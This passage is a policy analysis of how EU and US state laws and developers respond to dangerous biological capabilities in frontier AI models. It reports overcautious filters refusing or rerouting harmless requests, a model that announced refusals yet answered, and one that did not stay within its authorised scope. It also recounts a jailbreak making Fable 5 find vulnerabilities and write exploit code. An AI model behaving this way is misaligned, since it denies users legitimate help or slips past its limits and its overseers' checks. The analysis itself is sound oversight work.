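After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market. They must also provide the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to or safer than one already judged safe. Signatories can't train on the evaluators' tests without permission, and normally can't delay publication of the results by more than 30 business days. This is better access than many outside testers get now, although it comes after the model is on the market. Before release, a signatory that uses no outside evaluator must justify that decision in its report.

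That report must explain how the testers elicited the model's abilities and how its scores compare with people's, where such a comparison exists. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. By reading samples, testers noticed that GPT-5.5 sometimes announced a refusal and then gave much of the answer. But if one response in ten had that fault, five random samples would miss it 59 per cent of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and for biological tests it should do so routinely.

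Serious incidents have their own reporting deadlines. A signatory has five days to report the theft of a model's weights, ten to report a death and fifteen to report serious harm to someone's health, counted from when it learns that its model was involved. None of these deadlines applies to a dangerous test result, because it has harmed nobody. The signatory has to include the result in its report on the model, which may not be due for weeks.

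### How much the Code leaves to providers

Signatories must divide each of the four risks into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. They also describe the safeguards each tier would require and add a safety margin for errors in testing. They may put a model on the market only if they judge the risk acceptable. Otherwise they must strengthen the safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and assess it again.

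This is a real duty to respond to a finding, but the provider decides where the tiers begin. Suppose one company promises stronger safeguards if its model doubles a novice's chance of completing a laboratory task, and another promises them only for a fivefold increase. If both measure a threefold increase, the first has to act and the second can go ahead, even though their models are equally dangerous. The second would have to justify its threshold to the AI Office, but the Code sets no number that the Office could cite against it.

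The AI Office also gets the evidence late. A signatory must settle its general safety framework at least two weeks before launch and send it in within five business days of settling it. The report with the model's own test results is due only by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. The Office may therefore not see the full biological results until three weeks after the public gets the model. This is a serious weakness if the company has published the weights.

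### What the Commission can do

Since August 2026, the Commission has had four main powers over providers of general-purpose models:

| Article | Power | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | The Commission needs them to assess compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, using outside experts if it wishes | The documents are insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
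| 93 | Request mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" |
| 101 | Fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can enforce these requests by fining providers that withhold information, refuse access or ignore a requested measure.

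The European Commission's *Article 91* is the usual starting point, since it covers the documents that providers already have to keep. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office, after consulting a board of member states, test the model if those documents aren't enough. The office can also test it on the same terms to investigate a systemic risk, particularly if the scientific panel has raised an alert. The annotated *Article 92* shows that this power took effect a year after the providers' duties.

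The Commission set out the details in July in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Under the regulation, the Commission can demand the model's weights, access to the computers that host it, and any level of access that the provider's own staff have, including any access to versions without safeguards. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would record the Commission's access, which would help keep biological test questions secret. On paper, these rights are much stronger than those SecureBio had when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra.

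The Commission still needs people who know how to use that access. In February 2026, the AI Office chose SecureBio to develop biological threat evaluations, as part of a consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI. If the Commission appoints outside experts to test a model, it has to consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous twelve months, but these contracts don't automatically disqualify them. Some developers pay SecureBio for testing, so the Commission would have to consider those contracts before appointing it to evaluate one of their models. The Commission should at least publish its reasons for each appointment.

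### From a finding to an order

Article 93 of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission the power to change or remove a model, but no test result triggers that power automatically. Before the Commission can request mitigation of a systemic risk, its own evaluation must find "serious and substantiated concern". A worrying result from the developer or an outside tester can start an investigation but isn't enough for this request. The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model without such a finding, subject only to the general requirement that the measure be necessary and appropriate. It may also discuss the problem with the provider first and make any commitments the provider offers legally binding.

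Suppose outside testers tell a provider, a month before launch, that its model almost never refuses to help evade the checks on DNA orders. The provider's filters catch those requests, so it judges the risk acceptable, describes the problem in its report and launches the model. The AI Office sees the report no earlier than launch day. If it disagrees, it can ask for more documents, consult the board, obtain access to the model, run its own tests and request that the provider train the model to refuse. The model could remain on sale throughout.

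The July regulation provides a faster route. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, the Commission can order interim measures, including a ban on putting the model on the market, before it opens formal proceedings. This is the closest thing to an emergency power in the four laws, but it requires an apparent breach of the Act. A provider that tested its model carefully, reported everything and honestly misjudged the danger would argue that it had not breached the Act. The Commission could reply that the provider had failed in its duty to mitigate systemic risks. The Act doesn't specify how much mitigation is enough, so the case could depend on that question, which the Code leaves to the provider.

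Fines are slower because the Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. In the earlier example of a developer choosing between a thorough and a weak test, the fine had to exceed $29.4 million if inspectors caught half of all weak tests. If a euro is treated as equal to a dollar, the EU's ceiling reaches that amount at a turnover of 980 million. A smaller provider might still save money on average by testing badly. Actual fines could also be well below the ceiling, because they must be proportionate and the Commission must consider a provider's commitments under the Code.

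As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any fine, restriction or recall under these powers. This is unsurprising after four months, given the steps involved. It is also weak evidence of how strict the AI Office is in practice, because officials can settle a problem privately, without a formal decision.

### GovAI's proposals for the EU

In an October 2026 report, GovAI examined how these rules work for biological risk and identified three problems. Providers use different methods, comparison groups and reporting formats, so the AI Office can't easily compare their results. They mostly evaluate the standard product and less consistently consider other uses, such as trusted access programmes. The Office also has limited information about how providers monitor biological findings, report them to senior staff and respond to them, before and after release.

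Trusted access deserves more attention than it gets, because a dishonest scientist or someone with a stolen account could misuse a version with fewer filters. Good test results for the public version don't show that the less filtered one is safe.

GovAI makes nine recommendations and identifies five priorities. Providers should:

- evaluate the biological risks of trusted access
- set up processes for monitoring biological risks after release, escalating them and reporting incidents
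- report how well their safeguards work against biological misuse, including under attack
- link each capability threshold to a named response
- report biological uplift in a standard format

The standard format may be the easiest to achieve, since providers already produce most of the information. It would let the AI Office see whether a company's baseline was novices with the internet alone or novices with the internet and a good textbook. Linking thresholds to responses is more ambitious. It would show in advance whether a company planned to add a filter, limit access or delay the release, so any departure from that plan would be obvious.

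But the company that waits for a fivefold increase could name an excellent response and never have to use it, because its threshold is so high. To prevent this, the AI Office would have to set a minimum threshold itself, or at least reject thresholds that are clearly too high. GovAI presents its recommendations as ways to meet the Code's existing requirements, so most of the improvement could come without a new law, although some recommendations would need new guidance from the Office or a revised Code.

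GovAI belongs to the same consortium as SecureBio and so works for the office it is advising. Its staff therefore see the problem up close, but they also have a reason to favour reforms that create more work for evaluators, as most of the five priorities would. Still, Epoch AI had earlier found problems similar to those GovAI describes.

### California: publish a plan and follow it

As signed by Governor Gavin Newsom in September 2025, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. The main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a small company with a very capable model would escape most of the law. The EU's duties depend on the model, regardless of the company's income.

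The law addresses "catastrophic risk", which includes a model giving expert-level help with making or releasing a biological weapon. The harm has to exceed 50 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This threshold comes close to the outcomes that Pannu and colleagues would prioritize, although an epidemic would cause far more than 50 casualties.

Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess whether a model has capabilities that could pose such a risk, what thresholds they use and how they reduce the danger. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far they involved outside evaluators, though the law doesn't require them to involve any. The law also doesn't specify a biological test, a comparison group or a minimum effort, so a developer could comply with a framework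 built around a set of questions that had become too easy for its model.

The framework has legal force once the company has published it. If a developer promises to test every new model for biological uplift and then skips the test, the state's attorney general can sue. Under the voluntary system, breaking such a promise would mostly have damaged the company's reputation. But the developer can rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that dislikes a test result could therefore carry on by raising its threshold, though doing so would cause it some embarrassment.

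Under California's SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models inside the company, which the public wouldn't otherwise hear about. The law doesn't give anyone in the state government the power to stop a release.

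The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, the weak test saved the developer $14.7 million, so one fine wouldn't deter it even if the state caught every offender. The state could also penalise a weak test only if the company had promised a better one. The penalty might still get a large company to file a report on time, since filing costs little and filing late looks bad.

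### The argument for starting with disclosure

Supporters of SB 53 see it as a way to gather evidence for later rules. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too soon, but may expose society to serious harm if they wait. Under SB 53, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check the companies' claims. Singer and colleagues call this approach "trust but verify" and consider it a first step that California will need to strengthen.

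The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports this approach from a more free-market position. It argues that regulation should start with compulsory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

This is persuasive for test methods. A legislature that had written the best biological question set of 2024 into law would now require a test that leading models easily pass. It is less persuasive as a reason to let developers decide the minimum testing effort. A rule that testers must have three weeks, a version of the model without safeguards and a comparison group would go out of date more slowly and make the disclosed evidence much more useful.

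Verification is also the less developed part of California's approach. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that the state needs a stronger system of evaluation and must ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Officials can't judge a published summary unless they or a trustworthy tester have had access to the model. The European Commission can demand that access, while California has to rely mostly on what the company discloses.

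Some of the people who worked on the Carnegie report joined organisations with an interest in the law after finishing their work on it. One contributor moved to Anthropic and another to California's Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group joined OpenAI. The report's call for stronger verification doesn't obviously favour the companies.

### New York and Illinois

SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to Singer and colleagues. The American Enterprise Institute says all three state laws center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

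New York nearly enacted a stronger rule. The version of its RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have had a legal duty to act on a dangerous finding, although they would still have been the first to judge whether a risk was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, and the final version doesn't include the ban.

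The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, whereas California usually allows 15 days. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The office could build expertise that an attorney general's staff would probably lack, but it will depend on developers' own biological tests unless it can obtain independent ones.

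Illinois goes further on outside checks with SB 315, which introduces annual audits from 2028. An auditor might discover that a company ran fewer tests than it had promised, or that managers overruled their own biosecurity staff. But if auditors only compare a company with its own framework, a developer with undemanding tests can pass easily. If they may also judge whether the tests are good enough, the audits could expose the weak biological testing that the other state laws allow.

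An annual audit is also too slow to affect most releases. An auditor arriving months after a launch could criticise the decision to release the model and perhaps influence the next decision.

Congress could still replace the state laws with a federal one. For now, the four regimes leave different gaps between finding a dangerous capability and having to do something about it:

| Law | Biological testing | Outside check | Power over a release | Gap between finding and response |
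|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General duty to evaluate; signatories of the Code must assess biological risk | The Commission can test the model | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it | Providers set the thresholds, and the Commission may see the results only after launch |
| California SB 53 | As the developer's published framework provides | The attorney general can enforce the framework | None | The developer can choose a weak response, or rewrite its framework |
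| New York RAISE Act | As the developer's published protocols provide | A state office oversees developers | None, after legislators dropped the ban on unreasonable risk | Officials learn of incidents quickly but can't require a developer to hold back a model |
| Illinois SB 315 | As the developer's safety framework provides | Annual audits from 2028 | Relies on disclosure and audits, not approval | An audit may come long after the release |

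## What has happened when a model was judged dangerous?

No regulator seems to have used any of these four laws to hold back a model yet. When a model has looked dangerous, its developer has usually decided what to do, under a policy it wrote itself. The main exception is an order that the US government issued in June 2026 under export law, and that order was about hacking.

### Claude Opus 4: protections before a finding

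In 2025, Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), matched capability thresholds with sets of protections called AI Safety Levels. Until May of that year, Anthropic had released all its models under the second level, ASL-2. The company trained those models to refuse dangerous requests and protected their weights against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 adds defences against more sophisticated attackers, though not against governments.

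Claude Opus 4 was the first model released under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Anthropic's policy required these protections if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below one. Anthropic was still unsure whether Opus 4 needed them and chose to apply them before finishing its assessment. It had decided that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, but warned that later models might.

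The new measures were narrow. Filters called classifiers check the model's inputs and outputs, and block extended help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They aren't meant to stop the model from giving single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways past the filters, and checks past conversations for signs that people have tried to get around them.

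More than 100 security controls protect the weights. For example, two people have to approve access to them, and the company limits how fast data can leave its systems. If the weights take up one terabyte and the network lets out 10 megabytes a second, a thief would need almost 28 hours to copy them, which gives security staff time to notice.

Anthropic still released Opus 4. It said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold, but by June 2026 it had put the same kind of classifiers on all its recent frontier models.

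### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a tool that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" capability in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* states that the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but treated it as High as a precaution and applied the safeguards for that level. The agent was the first OpenAI product with the designation, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI then took the same precaution with the reasoning version of GPT-5, according to the *GPT-5* system card.

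*ChatGPT Agent*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, found that the agent performed much like earlier models such as o3. If so, OpenAI may have become more cautious without the underlying model becoming much more dangerous. OpenAI may also have been more cautious because the agent could use a computer and was expected to reach more people. *ChatGPT Agent* also criticizes OpenAI for not saying whether it had put in place the security controls required at the High capability level, and argues that the standard is too vague for outsiders to disprove a claim that it had.

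The companies had to decide before anyone had results from the laboratory trial of novices, which was still running. The trial later found no clear benefit from models of that generation.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's early policy promised to withhold any model that tests showed was too risky until the company had adequate protections, a stronger commitment than adding filters. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a May 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this promise and accuses Anthropic of weakening its commitments.

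In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The reason, as the headline indicates, was competition, which is also one of the main arguments for a legal duty.

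The news site Transformer headlined its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The criticism is fair, because leading developers often release comparable models within months of each other, so few will be far enough ahead for the condition to apply. Two companies with equally dangerous models could each cite the other as the reason to continue. California's law wouldn't have prevented the change, since it lets developers rewrite their frameworks.

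The current policy relies more on disclosure. Anthropic regularly publishes Risk Reports that cover all its models together, and it must publish an analysis of any new model that is significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. Outsiders can learn more about the company's reasoning than before, but the company no longer makes a firm promise to stop.

### The first threshold crossed, the second in doubt

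Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 defines the policy's two current thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known, potentially catastrophic weapon and use it.

The CB-2 threshold covers new weapons, which would normally require one of a small number of world-leading specialists to develop. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could develop such a weapon from start to finish with the model in place of that specialist.

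On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, has extra filters for biology and hacking. Mythos 5, which is for vetted partners, has some of those filters removed.

Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether the model had reached CB-1. The model scored 56 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, far above the expert average. It scored 0.77 and 0.91 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. It did much worse at evading the checks on DNA orders, producing workable designs for only two of ten targets. But earlier models had performed strongly enough that Anthropic would have needed compelling evidence to put this one below the threshold, so it treated the model as CB-1 and kept the ASL-3 protections.

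The best evidence for CB-2 came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease beat all three teams with one. The graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

With only six teams, those without a specialist would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five, even if all the teams were equally good. But a tie between teams with and without specialists would also be worrying, because it would suggest that the model had made up for the missing expertise. Every team had the model, so the graders could only estimate how much time it saved.

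Other results gave less cause for concern. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it sometimes continued with a plan after identifying a flaw in it. In a separate trial, five teams of three used it to draw up attack scenarios, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic couldn't check in a laboratory whether the model's designs would work.

It concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this a "much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It also judged that without safeguards, the model could probably speed up expert teams working on a new weapon and materially improve their chances. A model can therefore seriously help the most capable attackers and still fall below the threshold, because it assists their specialists without replacing them.

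Anthropic added protections even though it didn't classify the model as CB-2 under its policy. When someone asks Fable 5 for help with frontier biology, a classifier passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Vetted researchers can apply for access to the full capability. Anthropic still thought a determined government would have a significant chance of gaining that access, for instance by stealing the weights. It rated the overall risk of a catastrophe from new weapons as low, but higher than for any previous model.

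The first version of the filter was very broad because Anthropic had put coverage ahead of precision in order to launch sooner. It switched people with ordinary health questions to the older model. In August the company reduced these biology-related switches by about 85 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Fable 5.1, the successor released in September, came with a biology access programme that Anthropic had developed with the US government, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*.

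Anthropic reached the same verdict on Claude Opus 5 in July, CB-1 but not CB-2, and repeated it for Mythos 5.1 in September "with some uncertainty". *Review of the CB risk determination*, a post on the forum LessWrong, agrees that Mythos 5.1 is probably below CB-2 but objects mainly to how Anthropic reached that verdict. Anthropic relied heavily on the opinions of possibly fewer than ten experts. It disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological risks, although it had sought one for other risks. A second opinion would be most useful when a judgement is this close to a threshold. The reviewers also suspect that Anthropic gave the model too little computing time on one design task, which would make its score too low.

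### The order against Fable 5

Three days after the June launch, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw both models because a jailbreak had raised fears of cyberattacks, not biological attacks.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities that its filters should have kept it from discussing. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Amazon called administration officials on the evening of 11 June, and at least five other companies raised concerns, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

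The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without giving details of the threat. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) also attributes the 90-minute deadline to a source familiar with Anthropic, so the figure comes from only one side. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an official complained that the company hadn't taken the request seriously enough.

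The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reports that automated work stopped halfway through and some companies moved to rivals, including cheaper Chinese models.

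Anthropic tested the jailbreak on other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight that it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic was defending its own product, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom it had shown Amazon's report, also thought the government had overreacted.

On 26 June the government let some trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the order entirely on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. By then the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests. CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both very strong, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

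### What an improvised remedy can and can't do

The order took both models offline about a day after Amazon's call, while an ordinary investigation under the EU AI Act could take months. If Fable 5 had been giving strangers real help starting an epidemic, that speed might have mattered more than anything else.

But export law is an awkward way to make a model safe, because it controls where technology goes and who receives it. If Anthropic had been able to tell American users from foreign ones, an American could have kept using the jailbreak while a British hospital lost access to the model. The order also cut off Mythos 5, which vetted partners were using to defend critical software.

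The legal basis was uncertain too. The letter relied partly on a rule against technology reaching foreign military intelligence and partly on a law about emerging technologies essential to national security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had previously advised, in three opinions still on its website, that using software remotely was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The military intelligence rule would fit even worse in a biological case where the feared user was a lone novice inside the United States.

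Anthropic also had no published standard to meet, so it couldn't know how severe a jailbreak had to be to justify a recall, or what repair would end the recall. The company thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law. It has since begun drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A similar scale could work for biology, although publishing the examples would be riskier.

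The order also affected other companies. An official told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration. On 26 June, at the government's request, another developer gave its new models to a small group of trusted partners first. Neither the June executive order nor any act of Congress required the developer to do so. A company that has just seen a competitor lose its main product overnight will probably agree to such a request. But the public can't see the terms, and the next administration may ask for something different.

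### The scientists Anthropic blocked

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published a report on five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, in War on the Rocks, reports that the users hid their countries and asked for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. Anthropic blocked the activity. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, stresses that the company did so voluntarily and that no legal safeguard would have stopped the users if it hadn't.

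These cases are evidence that trained people, whom the laboratory trial didn't cover, use chatbots for sensitive work. They don't prove that anyone was building a weapon. Scientists also study dangerous pathogens to develop vaccines and treatments, and people hide their location for many reasons, including to get round a company's regional restrictions.

Five is also only the number that Anthropic found and chose to publish, so it doesn't show how often such requests occur or how many users got past the filters undetected. A blocked user can try another company's model or download one with open weights. Developers that don't monitor their users will have nothing to report, and may look safer as a result.

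A law could require developers to report cases like these to the authorities. The incident-reporting deadlines in the EU's Code of Practice mostly depend on a theft or actual harm, so a blocked request would probably not trigger them.

### Who decided, and how sure were they?

| Case | Who decided | Evidence of danger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic | Could not yet rule it out | Released with ASL-3 protections |
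| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | OpenAI | Not definitive | Released with extra safeguards |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, biology, June 2026 | Anthropic | Treated as CB-1; close to CB-2 | Released, with frontier biology reserved for vetted users |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, hacking, June 2026 | Commerce Department | Disputed | Withdrawn worldwide, then restored |
| Five groups of requests, September 2026 | Anthropic | Possible weapons use, intent unproven | Use blocked; model stayed on sale |

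In the biological cases, developers acted without waiting for proof that their models were dangerous. This was sensible, since proof would require either a very large trial or a disaster. They also gave up little by acting early, because they added filters and released the models anyway. OpenAI made the same kind of decision when it repaired GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals before launch.

Anthropic was less consistent about how to treat uncertain cases. For CB-1, it assumed that a model had crossed the threshold unless there was compelling evidence that it hadn't. For CB-2, it classified a model near the threshold as below it. Under the rule it applied to Opus 4 in 2025, a model that close would probably have counted as above the threshold. There may be good scientific reasons for the difference, but a company also has more to lose from a CB-2 classification, and nobody outside Anthropic could overrule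 its decision.

There seems to be no public case of anyone stopping a release on biological grounds. The nearest is Anthropic's decision to keep Fable 5's frontier biology from the general public. Developers have held back whole models for other reasons. In September 2026, OpenAI halted the roll-out of a new model over safety concerns (Science Media Centre, *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*). The model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In November, Anthropic delayed its newest model by six weeks to improve its safeguards against hacking, and its chief executive said the delay could be longer if he wasn't satisfied by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

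These delays show that leading companies can delay a release when they are worried enough. None of the delays was over biological risk, perhaps because filters have been an adequate response so far, or because developers set their thresholds too high to require more. The public record may also be incomplete, because a company that abandons a model after a bad result on a biological evaluation doesn't have to tell anyone.

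## Which remedies are available, and how well does each work?

Developers have usually responded to worries about a model's biological abilities by adding filters, but they can also take stronger measures, up to halting training. DNA synthesis companies also check their orders, and some biosecurity specialists consider this the most promising remedy.

There is much more data on refusals than on monitoring users or securing model weights, because outsiders can test refusals through an ordinary account. Hardly anyone outside a company can measure how well it does the other two, so the case for them rests more on reasoning than on results.

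### Refusals and filters

A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests by showing it such requests and rewarding it for declining them. Filters are separate programs. For a biological model, they can screen the sequences it produces, which is one of the methods *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* lists.

Refusals and filters work best against someone who asks openly and gives up easily. Both are also quick to put in place. OpenAI repaired GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals in only a week, and a company can add a filter without retraining the model, though it can loosen the filter just as easily.

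A model with a high refusal rate can still give a persistent user a good chance of getting an answer. Meta claimed that its Muse Spark model refused 98 per cent of bioweapons requests, according to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026). If every request had an independent 2 per cent chance of success, someone who tried 50 of them would have a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that refuses one request will probably refuse similar ones, though a wording that works once will probably work again.

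Attackers can also use jailbreaks. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) sets a minimal standard that covers only readily accessible jailbreaks, and several frontier models don't meet it. MeriTalk reported in November that investigators from the US Government Accountability Office got usable information from four popular chatbots in less than 12 hours each. These covert tests covered explosives and the power grid but not biology.

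Researchers bear the cost of overcautious filters. The most cautious model that Marshall and colleagues tested refused almost a quarter of the harmless requests.

### Watching accounts

A filter usually checks one exchange at a time. Account monitoring covers a user's whole history, so it can flag someone who gets an answer after 49 refusals, even if that answer looks harmless. Staff can then suspend the account or alert the authorities.

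Finding dangerous users is laborious because they are rare. A company might have a million users who ask about biology, 20 of whom mean harm. If its software flags 16 of the 20 and one in a thousand of everyone else, reviewers have about 1,016 accounts to examine, which takes about 508 hours at half an hour each. Suspending every flagged account immediately would lock out about 1,000 harmless people, but waiting for the reviewers would give the 16 more time to use the model.

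The company can restore an account it suspended by mistake, but it can't take back advice it has already given. A banned user can also open a new account or go to another company, though this would be harder if companies shared information. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) says that relaying misuse signals to law enforcement is an increasingly crucial complement to refusals and access controls. All three work for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation that endorsed the INHR recommendations and wants to develop ways to relay these signals. Scientists might reasonably worry about strangers reading their unpublished ideas, so a company would need strict rules about who can see flagged conversations.

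### Managed access

Managed access takes time to set up because a developer has to check who the applicants are, where they work and what they want to do before giving them a version of the model with fewer filters. Anthropic's biology access programme started about three months after Fable 5. Once a programme is running, the developer can cut off a user within minutes.

Vetting keeps out anonymous strangers but does much less against dishonest scientists, who are also the people best able to use what the model provides. GovAI therefore recommends extra oversight wherever a developer relaxes a model's restrictions for vetted researchers. For example, the developer could keep full records of these researchers' accounts and have a biologist read a sample every week.

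The checks burden some researchers more than others. A virologist at a famous university will probably pass them easily, while one at a small institute abroad may wait weeks or lack the right paperwork.

### When are safeguards good enough?

GovAI's June 2026 proposal for a common standard makes seven recommendations under four principles:

- Developers should report results on shared benchmarks for each category of biological risk, and say how often they block harmless requests. They should also report how easily testers can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs afterwards.
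- They should judge the safeguards separately for each major way they offer a model.
- They should specify how safeguards will become stronger as uplift increases, and reassess them after new findings.
- They should give vetted researchers access to more capable models, with oversight to compensate for weaker restrictions.

Under this approach, a developer would have to show that the protections on a particular version were adequate against a particular kind of attacker, so no single refusal rate would be enough. GovAI sketches how evaluators could combine the results into "safeguard levels" for this purpose.

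A regulator might define the first level as stopping a novice who uses published jailbreaks, and the second as withstanding a week of attempts by a trained biologist. A chatbot that helps novices but adds little to an expert's knowledge would need the first level, while one that seriously helps experts would need the second.

GovAI recommends that developers specify in advance how protections should increase as uplift rises within a tier. This would have applied to Fable 5, which stayed in the same tier as earlier models although it was much closer to the next threshold.

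Reporting results separately for each version would also reveal weak safeguards that an average can hide. If a model resists 95 per cent of attacks through the developer's app and 60 per cent through a partner's website, the average is 77.5 per cent. But attackers will use the partner's website, so the safeguard level should be based on the lower figure.

GovAI describes the framework as preliminary. Current evaluations mostly cover the model's own safeguards and don't address access controls or monitoring after release. Any safeguard level would therefore be least reliable for trusted-access versions, which depend most on those measures.

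### Taking the knowledge out

Refusals, monitoring and managed access are meant to keep the wrong people from getting dangerous knowledge out of a model, but they leave that knowledge in the model. A developer can instead exclude hazardous material from the training data, or use further training to remove the knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning. The Frontier Model Forum finds that such methods are common for language models and increasingly common for biological tools.

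A jailbreak can't extract what a model never learned, and this protection remains even if somebody steals the weights. But an attacker may be able to supply the missing material or train the model on it. Other scientists trained Evo on such material within weeks, for harmless reasons. Some developers have tried "weight-locking", which is meant to limit what a model can regain through further training. The Forum makes no claim about the best combination of safeguards, because researchers are still working out how to measure resistance to new attacks.

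Data removal is a poor emergency measure. A developer can try unlearning on an existing model, but properly excluding the data means training it again, which could take months. Restoring the knowledge later also takes more training.

Leaving virology out of a model's training can also hinder researchers more than any filter would. A developer can lift a filter for a vaccine laboratory, but a model trained without virology is of little use to anyone who studies viruses. The developer could train a second model that includes virology for vetted users, but this would be expensive.

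### Protecting the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without any filter, monitoring or identity check. Most of the other safeguards therefore depend on stronger security for the weights, though this security does not stop people from misusing an ordinary account.

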